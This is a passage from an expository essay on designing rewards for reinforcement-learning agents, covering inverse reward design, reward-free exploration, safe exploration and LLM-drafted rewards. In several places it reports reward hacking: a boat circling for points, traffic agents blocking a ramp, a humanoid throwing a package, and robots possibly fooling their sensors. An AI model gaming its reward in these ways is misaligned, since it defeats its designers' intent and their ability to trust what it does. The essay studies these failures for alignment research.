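| Common mediocre output scored low | Beneficial | Training doesn't stall there |

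The analysis assumes a simplified model, a single prompt and exact calculations of each training step, but Shang and colleagues also ran tests with real language models. They trained each of four small models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model in place of the true reward. Reward models are usually judged by how often they rank a preferred answer first, but this measure was a poor guide to how much the true reward improved. A modified measure, which ignores ranking mistakes when the worse answers score below the model's average, usually did better. Even so, the correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

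In another test, a model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the answer met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

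These findings weaken the case for exact accuracy, but there are two kinds of benign error. A low score for a mediocre output would not mislead even a perfect maximiser, since the best output still has the highest score. A high score for a very improbable output, however, is benign only because training is limited. Shang and colleagues' guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and longer training requires the output to be more improbable at the start. The gas-filled room could be a benign error for an agent that rarely presses the third switch and trains briefly, but it is a disaster for an agent that finds the highest score available.

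### The best reward for a limited agent

If the right reward depends on the learner, the designer can search directly for the one that gives the best results. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, taking evolution as their model. A later version, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out, defines the optimal reward as

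r* = arg max_{r ∈ R} E_{M∼P} E_{h∼M⟨A(r)⟩} [F(h)].

Here R is the set of rewards the designer is willing to consider, and P gives the probability of each possible environment M. M⟨A(r)⟩ means that agent A acts in M and learns from reward r, producing a history h. F scores that history by the designer's own standard. The formula picks the reward whose histories have the highest average score. If R includes the true reward, the chosen reward's average score is at least as high as the true reward's.

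Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of its four corners, which makes six possible environments. A closed box can contain food. After opening a box, the agent has one step to eat the food before it disappears. The designer scored the agent by how much food it ate. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life, and food in every closed box after that.

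The researchers tried about 54,000 rewards. The table compares the best of them with the best reward that depended only on eating. The agent is full for one step after a meal and hungry otherwise.

| Situation | Best reward based only on eating | Best reward overall |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
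| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The best reward function gives a hungry agent more reward when it opens a box than when it doesn't, although the designer doesn't care about boxes. An agent with this reward played with the empty boxes during the first half of its life, so it already knew how to reach and open them when food appeared. The agent rewarded only for food mostly waited beside one box for it to close again. Under some other reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but spent less time eating.

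An agent that knew the grid and could plan perfectly would not need an extra reward for opening empty boxes, since it could go straight to the boxes when food appeared. The extra reward makes up for what the learner doesn't know. It reflects only the fact that food comes from opening boxes, which is true in all six environments, so the agent must still learn where the boxes are.

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) shows how much the best reward can depend on a single fact, the length of the agent's life. In one grid, an agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry them past barriers to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing is worth more but took the agent about 12,000 steps to learn. The best reward led the agent to eat almost only worms if it lived up to 25,000 steps, and to fish if it lived 26,000 or more. A fully informed agent would have started fishing almost at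 once, so the designer's own values were the right reward for it.

Sorg describes other limits of agents that a reward can offset. For example, an agent with a poor model of part of its environment may do better with a penalty for going there, and one that cannot plan its own exploration may do better with a bonus for visiting places it is unsure about. Potential-based bonuses are safe in every environment, but sometimes none of them gives such agents the best reward.

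This approach produces the best reward function given what the designer knows, rather than a perfect one, and finding it does not require exploring the environment first. The designer still needs a list of possible environments with their probabilities, a way to simulate the agent in them and a way to score the results. If the list leaves out environments with the faulty heater, the search will find the reward function that is best when the heater works.

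### Which errors can a designer recognise as harmless?

A few kinds of error are tolerable in any environment, such as a very small error on every step or a potential-based bonus. Even for these, the designer must be sure that no outcome has a large error, which is hard without a complete list of outcomes.

For most other errors, the harm depends on facts outside the reward function. Omitting a feature is safe if the agent cannot gain reward by reducing that feature, or if the feature cannot fall far. A wrong score for a rare outcome is safe if the agent cannot make that outcome common. A wrong score during training may be safe because of the learner's starting habits, which engineers can measure by sampling its outputs before training. But a more capable agent may later find outcomes that never appeared in the sample, as happened in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation.

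The circularity argument therefore still applies to nearly perfect rewards, but it is weaker. The designer doesn't need to know every fact about the environment, and a rough limit on what can happen there is often enough. For example, a designer who knows that a robot cannot reach a vase can leave the vase out of the reward without knowing what it is worth.

A designer can also use the formula for the best reward to calculate how much it is worth to learn more about the environment. Suppose the heated room has no thermometer, so the designer can reward only presses of the red or blue switch, and there is a 10% chance that the electrician has swapped the wires. The best choice is to reward red, which gives an average true value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2, or 8.3. A designer who learned the wiring first could reward the right switch in either case and get 9, so checking the wires is worth at most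 0.7.

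## Can the designer explore first and write the reward afterwards?

A designer can find out whether a switch heats the room by pressing it, without a finished reward function. If an objective that simple is enough to guide exploration, premise 4 does not make the argument circular, and the designer can collect the facts before writing the reward.

### Exploring without a task

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proved that a designer can explore first and write the reward afterwards in a large class of environments. The environment has S states and A actions, and it returns to a starting state after each episode of H steps. In the first phase, the agent acts and records what happens, but gets no reward. In the second phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 for each step, and must use the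 records to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The records must be good enough for every such reward function at once, including one chosen to expose their gaps.

The algorithm has four stages:

1. Choose a state and a step number, and give the agent a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for everything else. An existing learning algorithm then finds policies that get there about as often as possible. Repeat this for every combination of state and step.
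2. Change each of these policies so that the agent picks a random action when it reaches its target.
3. Run many more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the collection, and record every transition.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting. When the real reward arrives, compute the best policy as if these estimates were exact.

The agent therefore has S × H objectives while it explores, but none of them depends on what the designer wants. A program can generate them from the list of states.

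Some states are hard to reach whatever the agent does. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if every policy reaches it then with probability below ε/(2SH²). There are at most S × H combinations of state and step, and the agent can earn at most H from any of them onwards, so ignoring these states changes a policy's expected total reward by at most ε/2.

Suppose the heated room has a third switch whose effect nobody knows. Each episode is a single press, and overnight someone airs the room and lets it cool. The agent's instruments can give three readings. The designer knows that reading 1 means cold and reading 2 means warm, but has never seen reading 3. The agent presses each switch 1,000 times. The red switch gives reading 2 on 893 presses and the blue switch on 211, and both give reading 1 on the rest. The third switch always gives reading 3.

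On one of these occasions the designer goes into the room and smells gas. They write a reward of 1 for reading 2, 0.5 for reading 1 and 0 for reading 3. From the counts, red is worth 0.893 × 1 + 0.107 × 0.5, or about 0.95, blue is worth about 0.61 and the third switch is worth 0, so the agent will press red. If a tenant later wants the room cold for storing vegetables, the designer can tell from the same records that blue is best, without testing the switches again.

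The designer could not have written this reward at the start because they did not know what reading 3 meant. They learned its meaning by using the objective "get reading 3".

### What ignorance of the reward costs

Jin and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that two other groups soon improved the dependence on H. *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) showed that about H³S²A/ε² episodes are enough. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that no algorithm can improve on this order of magnitude if the transition probabilities may differ from step to step.

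A designer who can list M candidate rewards needs less data. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs about SAH³ log(M)/ε² episodes. The table applies these formulas to an environment with 3 actions, 10 steps per episode and an ε of 0.2. The figures are rough because they leave out constants and other logarithmic factors.

| States | One reward, known in advance | 1,000 candidate rewards | Any reward at all |
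|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 750,000 | 5.2 million | 7.5 million |
| 100 | 7.5 million | 52 million | 750 million |
| 1,000 | 75 million | 520 million | 75 billion |

The last column grows faster because an agent that doesn't know the reward has to learn the probability of every possible next state, as the reward might favour any combination of them. An agent that knows the reward needs to learn only how good the next state is on average after each action. The extra data can still be worth collecting. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot arm that must learn dozens of tasks and a regulator who checks a system against several safety criteria after the data are collected.

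The circularity argument therefore fails in a finite environment that somebody can reset. Fixed-length episodes also avoid a problem that arises for safety goals with no time limit, where no number of trials was sure to reveal a very unlikely danger. A danger too unlikely to show up during exploration is also unlikely to occur within an episode's H steps.

That reassurance depends on keeping rewards between 0 and 1. With 10 states, 10 steps and an ε of 0.2, the algorithm ignores any state that every policy has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching. Suppose the harm from one outcome is a million times larger than the ordinary differences the designer cares about. Fitting that harm between 0 and 1 shrinks those differences to about a millionth of their size, so the designer needs an ε a million times smaller. The number of episodes grows with 1/ε², so it rises by a factor of a trillion.

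### Learning from drafts

A racing game or a robot's workshop has too many states for an agent to visit them all. In practice, designers write the reward by trial and error, using each draft as the objective for the next round of exploration.

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett et al., 2022) describes how researchers at Sony did this for GT Sophy, an agent that drives in the racing game Gran Turismo. They rewarded progress along the track and penalised leaving it, hitting a wall or losing traction. Within a day or two, the agent was faster alone on the track than 95% of the human players in their data. But with other cars around, it could get a high reward by following a fast opponent and never risking a collision. The researchers then added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for falling back.

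Collisions were harder to deal with because human stewards decide who is to blame in racing, and their rules are ambiguous and depend on context. The researchers tried to write penalties that assigned blame more accurately, but stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The researchers eventually penalised every collision, whoever was at fault, and added further penalties for collisions that people would probably consider unacceptable.

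In July 2021, a team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. The researchers then changed the training, the size of the network, the practice opponents and some of the rewards, and in October the agent won by 104 to 52. Since they changed so much at once, the scores do not show how much the new rewards contributed.

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to draft rewards. GPT-4 received a simulator's source code and a task description, and wrote 16 reward programs at a time. The system trained an agent on each, kept the best reward and gave GPT-4 a summary of how the value of each part of that reward had changed during training. The researchers ran five searches of five rounds each, which produced 400 drafts per task. The resulting rewards did better than human experts' rewards on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

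Eureka relied on numbers, and bad behaviour may not show up in them. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) used Eureka's method to teach a simulated humanoid to push a package to a target, but the humanoid threw the package instead. Their system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), also examines videos. GPT-5 divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each with a part for every subtask. RDA trains an agent on each reward and records a video of it. GPT-5 scores each video from 0 to 1 on every subtask and gives its reasons. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and the reward to correct the faults it found. RDA does this five times.

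In the package task, the humanoid trained on an early draft of the reward leaned its upper body against the box and pushed it all the way to the target. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that moving the box forward earned nothing unless both hands were touching it. Over the rounds, the agent's score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68.

The table gives average results on two sets of simulated tasks. "Alignment" is a score for doing the task the way the instruction describes, while "success" means only that the agent reached the goal.

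| Source of the reward | Tabletop tasks (12): alignment | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks (4): alignment | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka's method | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

### Who decides which draft is better?

Anyone who revises a reward by trial and error needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, and that is also a specification. For GT Sophy, this specification consisted of lap times, race points and the opinions of stewards and test drivers.

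Eureka searches for a reward function by scoring candidates with a *fitness function* that the makers of each benchmark had already written. On 20 of the 29 tasks, this function checks only whether the robot succeeded. The benchmark makers had therefore stated the goal exactly before the search began, and the search turned it into a reward that was easier to learn from. This is useful, but it doesn't help a designer who cannot yet state the goal.

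*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that writing a fitness function is not necessarily easier than writing the reward. The researchers replaced the fitness function with GPT-4.1, which compared agents in pairs using video and driving data. One of the researchers also wrote comments on the best agent in each of four rounds. The instruction was to win races while obeying the usual rules and showing good sportsmanship.

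With these few comments from a person, all ten runs produced an agent that raced about as cleanly as GT Sophy, and three of the ten agents finished higher than GT Sophy on average. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of the ten runs produced an agent that raced cleanly enough. The test for clean racing also needed revision. Some agents took illegal shortcuts, which time spent touching other cars didn't measure, so the researchers also counted time spent off the track.

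Language models are imperfect judges of such films. GPT-4.1 agreed with human judges on 74% of pairs, nearly as often as the humans agreed with one another (79%). With only the films, its agreement fell to 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The alignment scores for RDA also come from GPT-4.1's judgments of films, so they deserve some caution, although a robot pushing a box may be easier to judge than a race. In the package example, GPT-5 added the requirement about hands based on an assumption about how to push a box that was not in the instruction.

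Mathewson (2024) argues in *The Reward Problem* that people are still the final judges of whether an agent's behaviour is good. Even the reward for winning at Go required a human decision. Players use several sets of rules, which give different results in rare cases, and the programmers had to choose one that gives every finished game a definite score.

Judging a result takes less foresight than writing a reward function, because a judge can recognise a bad result without having anticipated it. The stewards could tell that GT Sophy was too aggressive, although nobody could write down exactly when a driver is to blame. But a judge can assess only what an agent has already done, which is a serious drawback if even one occurrence is unacceptable.

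### When a trial cannot be repeated

A crash in a racing game does no harm, but Jin and colleagues' algorithm would be dangerous in a real house, because one of its temporary rewards would be for filling the room with gas.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that sufficiently thorough exploration always carries a danger of this kind. The proof concerns an agent in an environment that never restarts. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current situation. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as anyone could in the pit.

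Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either see the event happen or lose the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will eventually either be destroyed or become unable to destroy itself. The researchers call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer destroy itself.

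The proof depends on the fact that an asymptotically optimal agent must keep trying every action. Suppose an agent has tried some risky action nine times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance. In some possible environment that matches all its experience so far, the tenth attempt would bring the highest reward forever. The agent would fall short of the best reward in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. If each attempt at a risky action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is about 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 0.004%.

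The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward for ever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also assumes that opportunities for destruction keep arising in some recognisable situation, with a probability of success that does not shrink towards zero. Most importantly, it assumes that the agent is prepared for every environment a computer could simulate.

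A designer can drop the last assumption. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from a sufficient height. He never tried it, though he worried that he might be missing a great opportunity. An agent that weighs the likely benefit of an experiment against its downsides may also stop exploring and leave some questions unanswered. The theorem rules out an agent that assumes nothing, is sure to learn whatever it needs, and keeps both its life and its freedom, but it doesn't show that all exploration is fatal.

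### What the designer must say beforehand

To explore safely, an agent needs to be told before its first step what must not happen. This can take far less information than a reward function, because the designer doesn't have to say which of the permitted states are better. If an environment has 1,000 states and the designer wants to forbid three, picking out those three takes about 27 bits, whereas ranking all 1,000 from best to worst takes about 8,530. Such restrictions need not make exploration much longer, either, as the title of *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) states.

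But a list of forbidden states helps only if the agent can tell which actions lead to them. "Never fill the room with gas" doesn't help an agent that doesn't know what the third switch does. The designer has to add information about the environment, such as which switches are certainly safe. They could forbid all untested switches, but then the agent would never find out what the third one does.

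In their review of earlier work, Cohen and colleagues mention another approach, in which the agent takes only actions it can probably undo. This rule doesn't require a list of hazards, but the agent must already know enough to predict which actions it can undo.

Cohen and colleagues propose leaving the exploration to a mentor, who may be a person. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to let the mentor choose its actions when it expects to learn more from that. They prove that Mentee eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the probability that it asks for help falls towards zero.

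Mentee's test environment was a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of containing a permanent trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also earned more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

With this method the designer doesn't have to list any dangers, but the mentor has to avoid them, which usually means knowing about them. The method makes exploration safe, but Mentee could still generalise badly from what it has learned and walk into a trap while pursuing reward.

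### What early exploration misses

Eureka and RDA avoid permanent damage by training agents in simulators. But a simulator contains only what its makers put in. If they simulated the heated room before anybody knew about the leaking burner, the agent would never encounter gas, however many episodes it ran. Both systems' reward programs also read facts such as object positions directly from the simulator, whereas a real robot would need sensors, which it might learn to fool.

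Trial and error with trained agents can also miss things that a simulator contains, because it reveals only the places those agents reach. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, agents with small networks never discovered that they could raise the average speed by blocking the ramp. Jin and colleagues' guarantee covers every policy, so the designer can use the records to predict anything important that even a much more capable agent could do in the same finite environment.

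Wurman and colleagues describe another way this can happen, which they call the *exposure problem*. Some situations arise only if other drivers cooperate. To practise overtaking from another car's slipstream, GT Sophy had to be close behind an opponent on a long straight, which might not happen once in a whole race. If that opponent always kept to the right, GT Sophy would learn to pass only on the left. GT Sophy explored these situations only because the researchers, with help from a retired competitive player, already knew which ones mattered on each track and set them up deliberately.

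Releasing an agent also changes its environment. An agent that had raced only against copies of itself would not be ready for a human who brakes slightly earlier for a corner, and would get a penalty for hitting the car in front. So the researchers added older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers to the practice races. Human drivers may also change their tactics after racing against an agent a few times, and no test before its release can fully measure this.

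### Circle or drafts?

When mistakes can be corrected, the designer can still write the reward through a series of drafts. Even an incorrect draft is useful if it leads the agent to do something that shows the designer what to change. For example, GT Sophy's progress reward led it to stay behind a faster car, which showed its designers what to change.

A later draft of a reward may be worse than an earlier one. Booth and colleagues' participants often abandoned a reward that worked better than the one they finally chose. In Ma, Subramanian and colleagues' experiment, the quality of the rewards tended to diverge over the rounds without human comments. More attempts can help if the judge is good enough. On two of RDA's tasks, raising the number of rewards per round from one to eight increased average success from 0.20 to 1.0. But a designer can rarely be sure that no further draft is needed.

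Exploring first does not remove the circularity when a single trial can do permanent harm. If the gas from the third switch only smells bad, the designer can let the agent press it once and then write a better reward. If the gas explodes, the designer learns what the reward was missing too late to use it. To prevent the explosion, the designer would have needed to know something about the burner, or at least to keep the agent away from untested switches, before exploration began.

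## Can the agent work out what the designer left out?

Exploring the environment first fails when pressing an unknown switch once can do permanent harm. The agent might still avoid the harm if it treats a gap in its reward as something the designer never considered, and keeps away or asks. These proposals do not need a complete reward in advance, because the agent fills in part of it from other evidence. But the agent needs some knowledge to interpret that evidence. If the designer can supply this knowledge only after exploring, the proposal still depends on information the designer does not have in advance.

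### A reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot called Rob. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Rob then meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise. If Rob simply maximises the reward, it may drive straight through the lava.

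In their solution, Rob treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants and interprets it in light of the environment she wrote it for. People interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who says some of the apples are red usually means not all of them are, because otherwise they would have said "all". By the same reasoning, Alice's failure to mention lava is informative only if she had a reason to mention it.

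The method scores a history by multiplying each of its features, such as the number of steps on grass, by a weight and adding up the results. Call the true weights w\*, the weights Alice wrote w̃, and the environment she had in mind M̃. The main assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour in M̃ that is good by her own standard:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · V).

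Here V is the average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃, and β measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. If β is 0, she writes them at random. Bayes' rule then gives Rob's beliefs about the true weights:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) · exp(β · V) / Z(w\*).

P(w\*) is Rob's belief about w\* before he reads the reward. Z(w\*) is the sum of exp(β · V) over every reward Alice could have written, so computing it requires working out the behaviour each one would produce. This usually takes too much computation, so the researchers use approximations. In one, they treat the written reward as if Alice had given β demonstrations of good behaviour in M̃.

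### Why Rob stays unsure about lava

Suppose Rob assigns 90% probability to a true reward in which lava is harmless and 10% to one that subtracts 10 for each square of lava. Alice could have written a reward with no lava penalty or one with a penalty of 10. Let β be 1.

If Alice's map has no lava, Rob takes the same route under either written reward, so she is equally likely to write either, whatever she thinks of lava. Rob therefore learns nothing from the missing penalty, and the probability that lava is dangerous stays at 10%.

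Now suppose her map did have lava. The direct route crosses one square of it and is worth 5 before counting the lava, while a detour is worth 3. Rob takes the direct route if the reward omits the lava penalty and the detour if it includes it. If lava is harmless, Alice omits the penalty with probability e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), or about 88%. If crossing the lava subtracts 10, the direct route is worth −5, and she omits the penalty with probability e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e³), or about 0.03%.

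| Alice's map | Chance she omits the penalty if lava is harmless | Chance she omits it if lava is dangerous | Rob's belief that lava is dangerous, after seeing no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Lava on the direct route | 88% | 0.03% | 0.004% |

Being unsure isn't enough to keep Rob out of the lava, though. Suppose Rob chooses between the same two routes. The direct route is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4 on average and the detour is worth 3, so a robot that maximises the average crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have Rob draw a sample of possible true rewards and choose the route that does best in the worst case. At worst the direct route is worth −5 and the detour 3, so Rob takes the detour.

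Worst-case planning needs a common reference point for comparing the possible rewards. If the dangerous-lava reward gave 10 more to every route, it would rank the routes as before, but the worst case for the direct route would be 5 and Rob would cross the lava. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, the best was the value, under each possible reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produced in Alice's own environment. Subtracting this value makes Rob tend to behave as it would have there.

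### Four tests in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated maps they called Lavaland. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also had 5% lava. They measured how often a robot touched lava.

| Test | What the robot could detect | Why maximising the written reward was dangerous | Result of inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Grass, dirt, target and lava | The weight on lava was random | Reliably avoided lava |
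| Conflicting sensors | Grass, dirt and target, from each of two sensors | Lava looked like a target to one sensor and grass to the other | Reliably preferred targets on which both sensors agreed |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no indicator for lava | A reward fitted to the other terrain gave lava an arbitrary score | Similar to the simpler tests |
| Classified observations | A classifier's guess of grass, dirt or target | The classifier could mistake lava for a target | Much harder for every method |

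The third test is the most relevant to unknown environments, because neither Alice nor Rob has a concept of lava. Rob can still notice that a square's 50 numbers are unlike any in the design maps, and that many different rewards would have worked equally well in those maps. In the fourth test, the classifier assigns every square to a known category before Rob starts to reason, which hides much of this evidence.

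### What Rob must already know

Alice no longer needs to know that lava exists, so the method reduces what she must know in advance. But Rob must know which environment she had in mind. OpenAI's researchers adopted the CoastRunners score as their reward for the same game in which the boat later circled the lagoon. If Rob took the real game as the design environment, the method would treat the circling as evidence of what they wanted. Rob would need to know the game they imagined, which had no endless supply of targets.

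The true reward, or something close to it, must also be among the candidates Rob considers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if Rob described terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in its colour, probably no weighted sum of these amounts would match what Alice wants.

The method also assumes that Alice's reward works reasonably well in the environment she considered and that her mistakes are not systematic. The experts who wrote rewards for the hungry and thirsty agent often met neither condition, because they shared the habit of rating each state on its own.

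Caution makes Rob avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. For example, a robot that has never seen a giant pot of gold will go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases.

Finally, Rob can see where the lava is, but an agent that doesn't know what the third switch does cannot tell whether pressing it will lead to something new. Inverse reward design handles uncertainty about what outcomes are worth, so an agent that is unsure what its actions will do still needs some other reason to be careful.

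### Trusting uncertain rewards less

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that uses uncertainty in a similar way but doesn't model the designer. Several networks estimate the value of each action, and several annotators score it. If the networks or the annotators disagree, the agent treats the reward as less reliable and gives it less weight.

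In simulated grids and two simulated walking tasks, this method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods. It also kept safety violations close to zero when the annotators' scores contained 10% to 30% random noise. The annotators were also simulated, so the experiments did not test how well the method handles real people's mistakes.

Singha assumes that the reward is likely to be more wrong where there is more disagreement. This is reasonable for random noise and for situations the agent has rarely met, but people can agree and be wrong. If three annotators look at photographs of a warm room full of gas, all three may give it 1. The networks may disagree about the room at first, but as the agent visits it more often, they will all learn the same wrong value. The method therefore works best for errors that cause disagreement among the annotators or the networks,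 and doesn't help with an error they all share.

### Learning from a person along the way

An agent can also learn what a person wants while it is working. In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed in 2016, a person and an agent have the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The agent has a reason to watch the person and ask questions, because what it learns helps it get more reward.

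Suppose a tenant wants the room either warm or cold, and the agent thinks there is a 60% chance the tenant wants it warm. Each step at the right temperature gives a reward of 1, the agent can set the temperature reliably, and the discount factor is 0.9, so being right on every step is worth 10. Guessing "warm" has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the agent spends the first step asking the tenant to point at a switch, it gets no reward on that step, but if the tenant points at the right one, the total is 9. If the tenant does so with probability q, asking has an expected value of 9q, which is better than guessing when q is above two thirds.

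The designer doesn't have to write down the preferred temperature, but the agent has to know how the tenant's actions relate to their wishes. Suppose the electrician has swapped the wires and only the agent knows. A tenant who wants warmth points at red, which now cools the room. If the agent assumes the tenant knows about the swap, it concludes they want cold. Singha notes that assistance games need strong assumptions about human rationality, and here the agent also needs to know what the tenant believes.

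An agent may have to explore to understand the advice it gets. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) describes an agent at the start of four paths leading to different objects. An expert recommends the path to a carrot, but might prefer a treasure whose path is very hard to follow.

Suppose the treasure is worth three carrots but the agent has only a 20% chance of reaching it. The treasure path is worth 0.6 carrots on average, so the expert recommends the carrot. An agent that doesn't know the treasure is hard to reach will conclude that the expert prefers the carrot to the treasure. An agent that has explored the path learns only that the treasure is worth less than five carrots. If somebody later clears the path, this agent knows the old advice may no longer apply.

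Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's recommendations from what the agent has seen so far.
2. Calculate how much these estimates leave open about the reward.
3. Choose the exploration that should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about which policies could be best.
4. Explore, record the transitions and the expert's advice, and stop when the possible error is small enough.

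AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to reach a moderately good policy in the environment with four paths, compared with 17,800 for random exploration. In an environment made of two chains of states, it needed about 11,600, compared with 23,600. It had little or no advantage in some smaller environments, and it lost most of its advantage when it updated its exploration plan too rarely.

The algorithm is good evidence against a strong reading of premise 4, because the agent explores to learn about the reward, and this objective contains nothing the designer wants. But the mathematical guarantee requires a finite environment that restarts, so permanent damage is still a problem. It also requires an expert who can recommend the best action in any state the agent reaches. Such an expert already knows what the designer doesn't about how the paths behave, so the algorithm is useful if an expert exists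 but cannot help in an environment that nobody understands.

### Four explanations for one habit

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour. For example, these four pairs would all explain a tenant who always presses the red switch to warm the room.

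| What the tenant wants | How the tenant chooses |
|---|---|
| A warm room | Picks the best action |
| A cold room | Picks the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Presses red whatever the reward |
| To press red for its own sake | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always behave the same way. Observing behaviour in more situations does not necessarily help, because each candidate reward can still be paired with a planner that fits all the observations.

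Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't lead to the sensible account of a person. That account has to describe both the person's preferences and their biases, while an account like the third or fourth in the table needs little more than a description of their behaviour. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible account adds almost nothing to its length. The argument depends on the programming language used to measure length, and somebody could invent one in which the sensible account is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann think this would not happen in any reasonable language.

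To choose among the explanations, the agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, for example that people usually try to get what they want. Inverse reward design makes such an assumption by taking β to be positive. If β were negative, Alice would tend to write rewards that produce bad behaviour, and Rob would draw the opposite conclusions from the same reward.

This limit doesn't restore the circularity, because the designer can write a rough assumption about how people choose before any exploration. Such an assumption doesn't depend on the layout of a house or the wiring of its switches. It is hard to get right, though, because people make systematic mistakes that no simple assumption fully captures.

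### A good fit in the wrong room

Even if the agent has an accurate model of how people choose, the reward it infers may still fail in a different environment, as Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a move to the right is equally likely to take it straight right, up and right, or down and right. Two rewards can have the same average for every move on this grid but recommend opposite directions on a grid that isn't slippery.

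The heated room example can show why even a tiny change may be enough. Pressing red leaves the room warm with probability 0.9, and the true reward is 1 for warm and 0 for cold. A second reward differs from the true one only after a press of red, when it gives −99 if the room is warm and 900 if it is cold.

| Chance that red warms the room | Average true reward for pressing red | Average strange reward for pressing red |
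|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 | 0.91 | −9.09 |

With the original switch, the two rewards have the same average for every action, so watching a tenant can never distinguish them. When a slightly better heater raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.91, the strange reward makes blue the better switch, since pressing blue is still worth 0.2. With more extreme numbers, an even smaller change would do the same.

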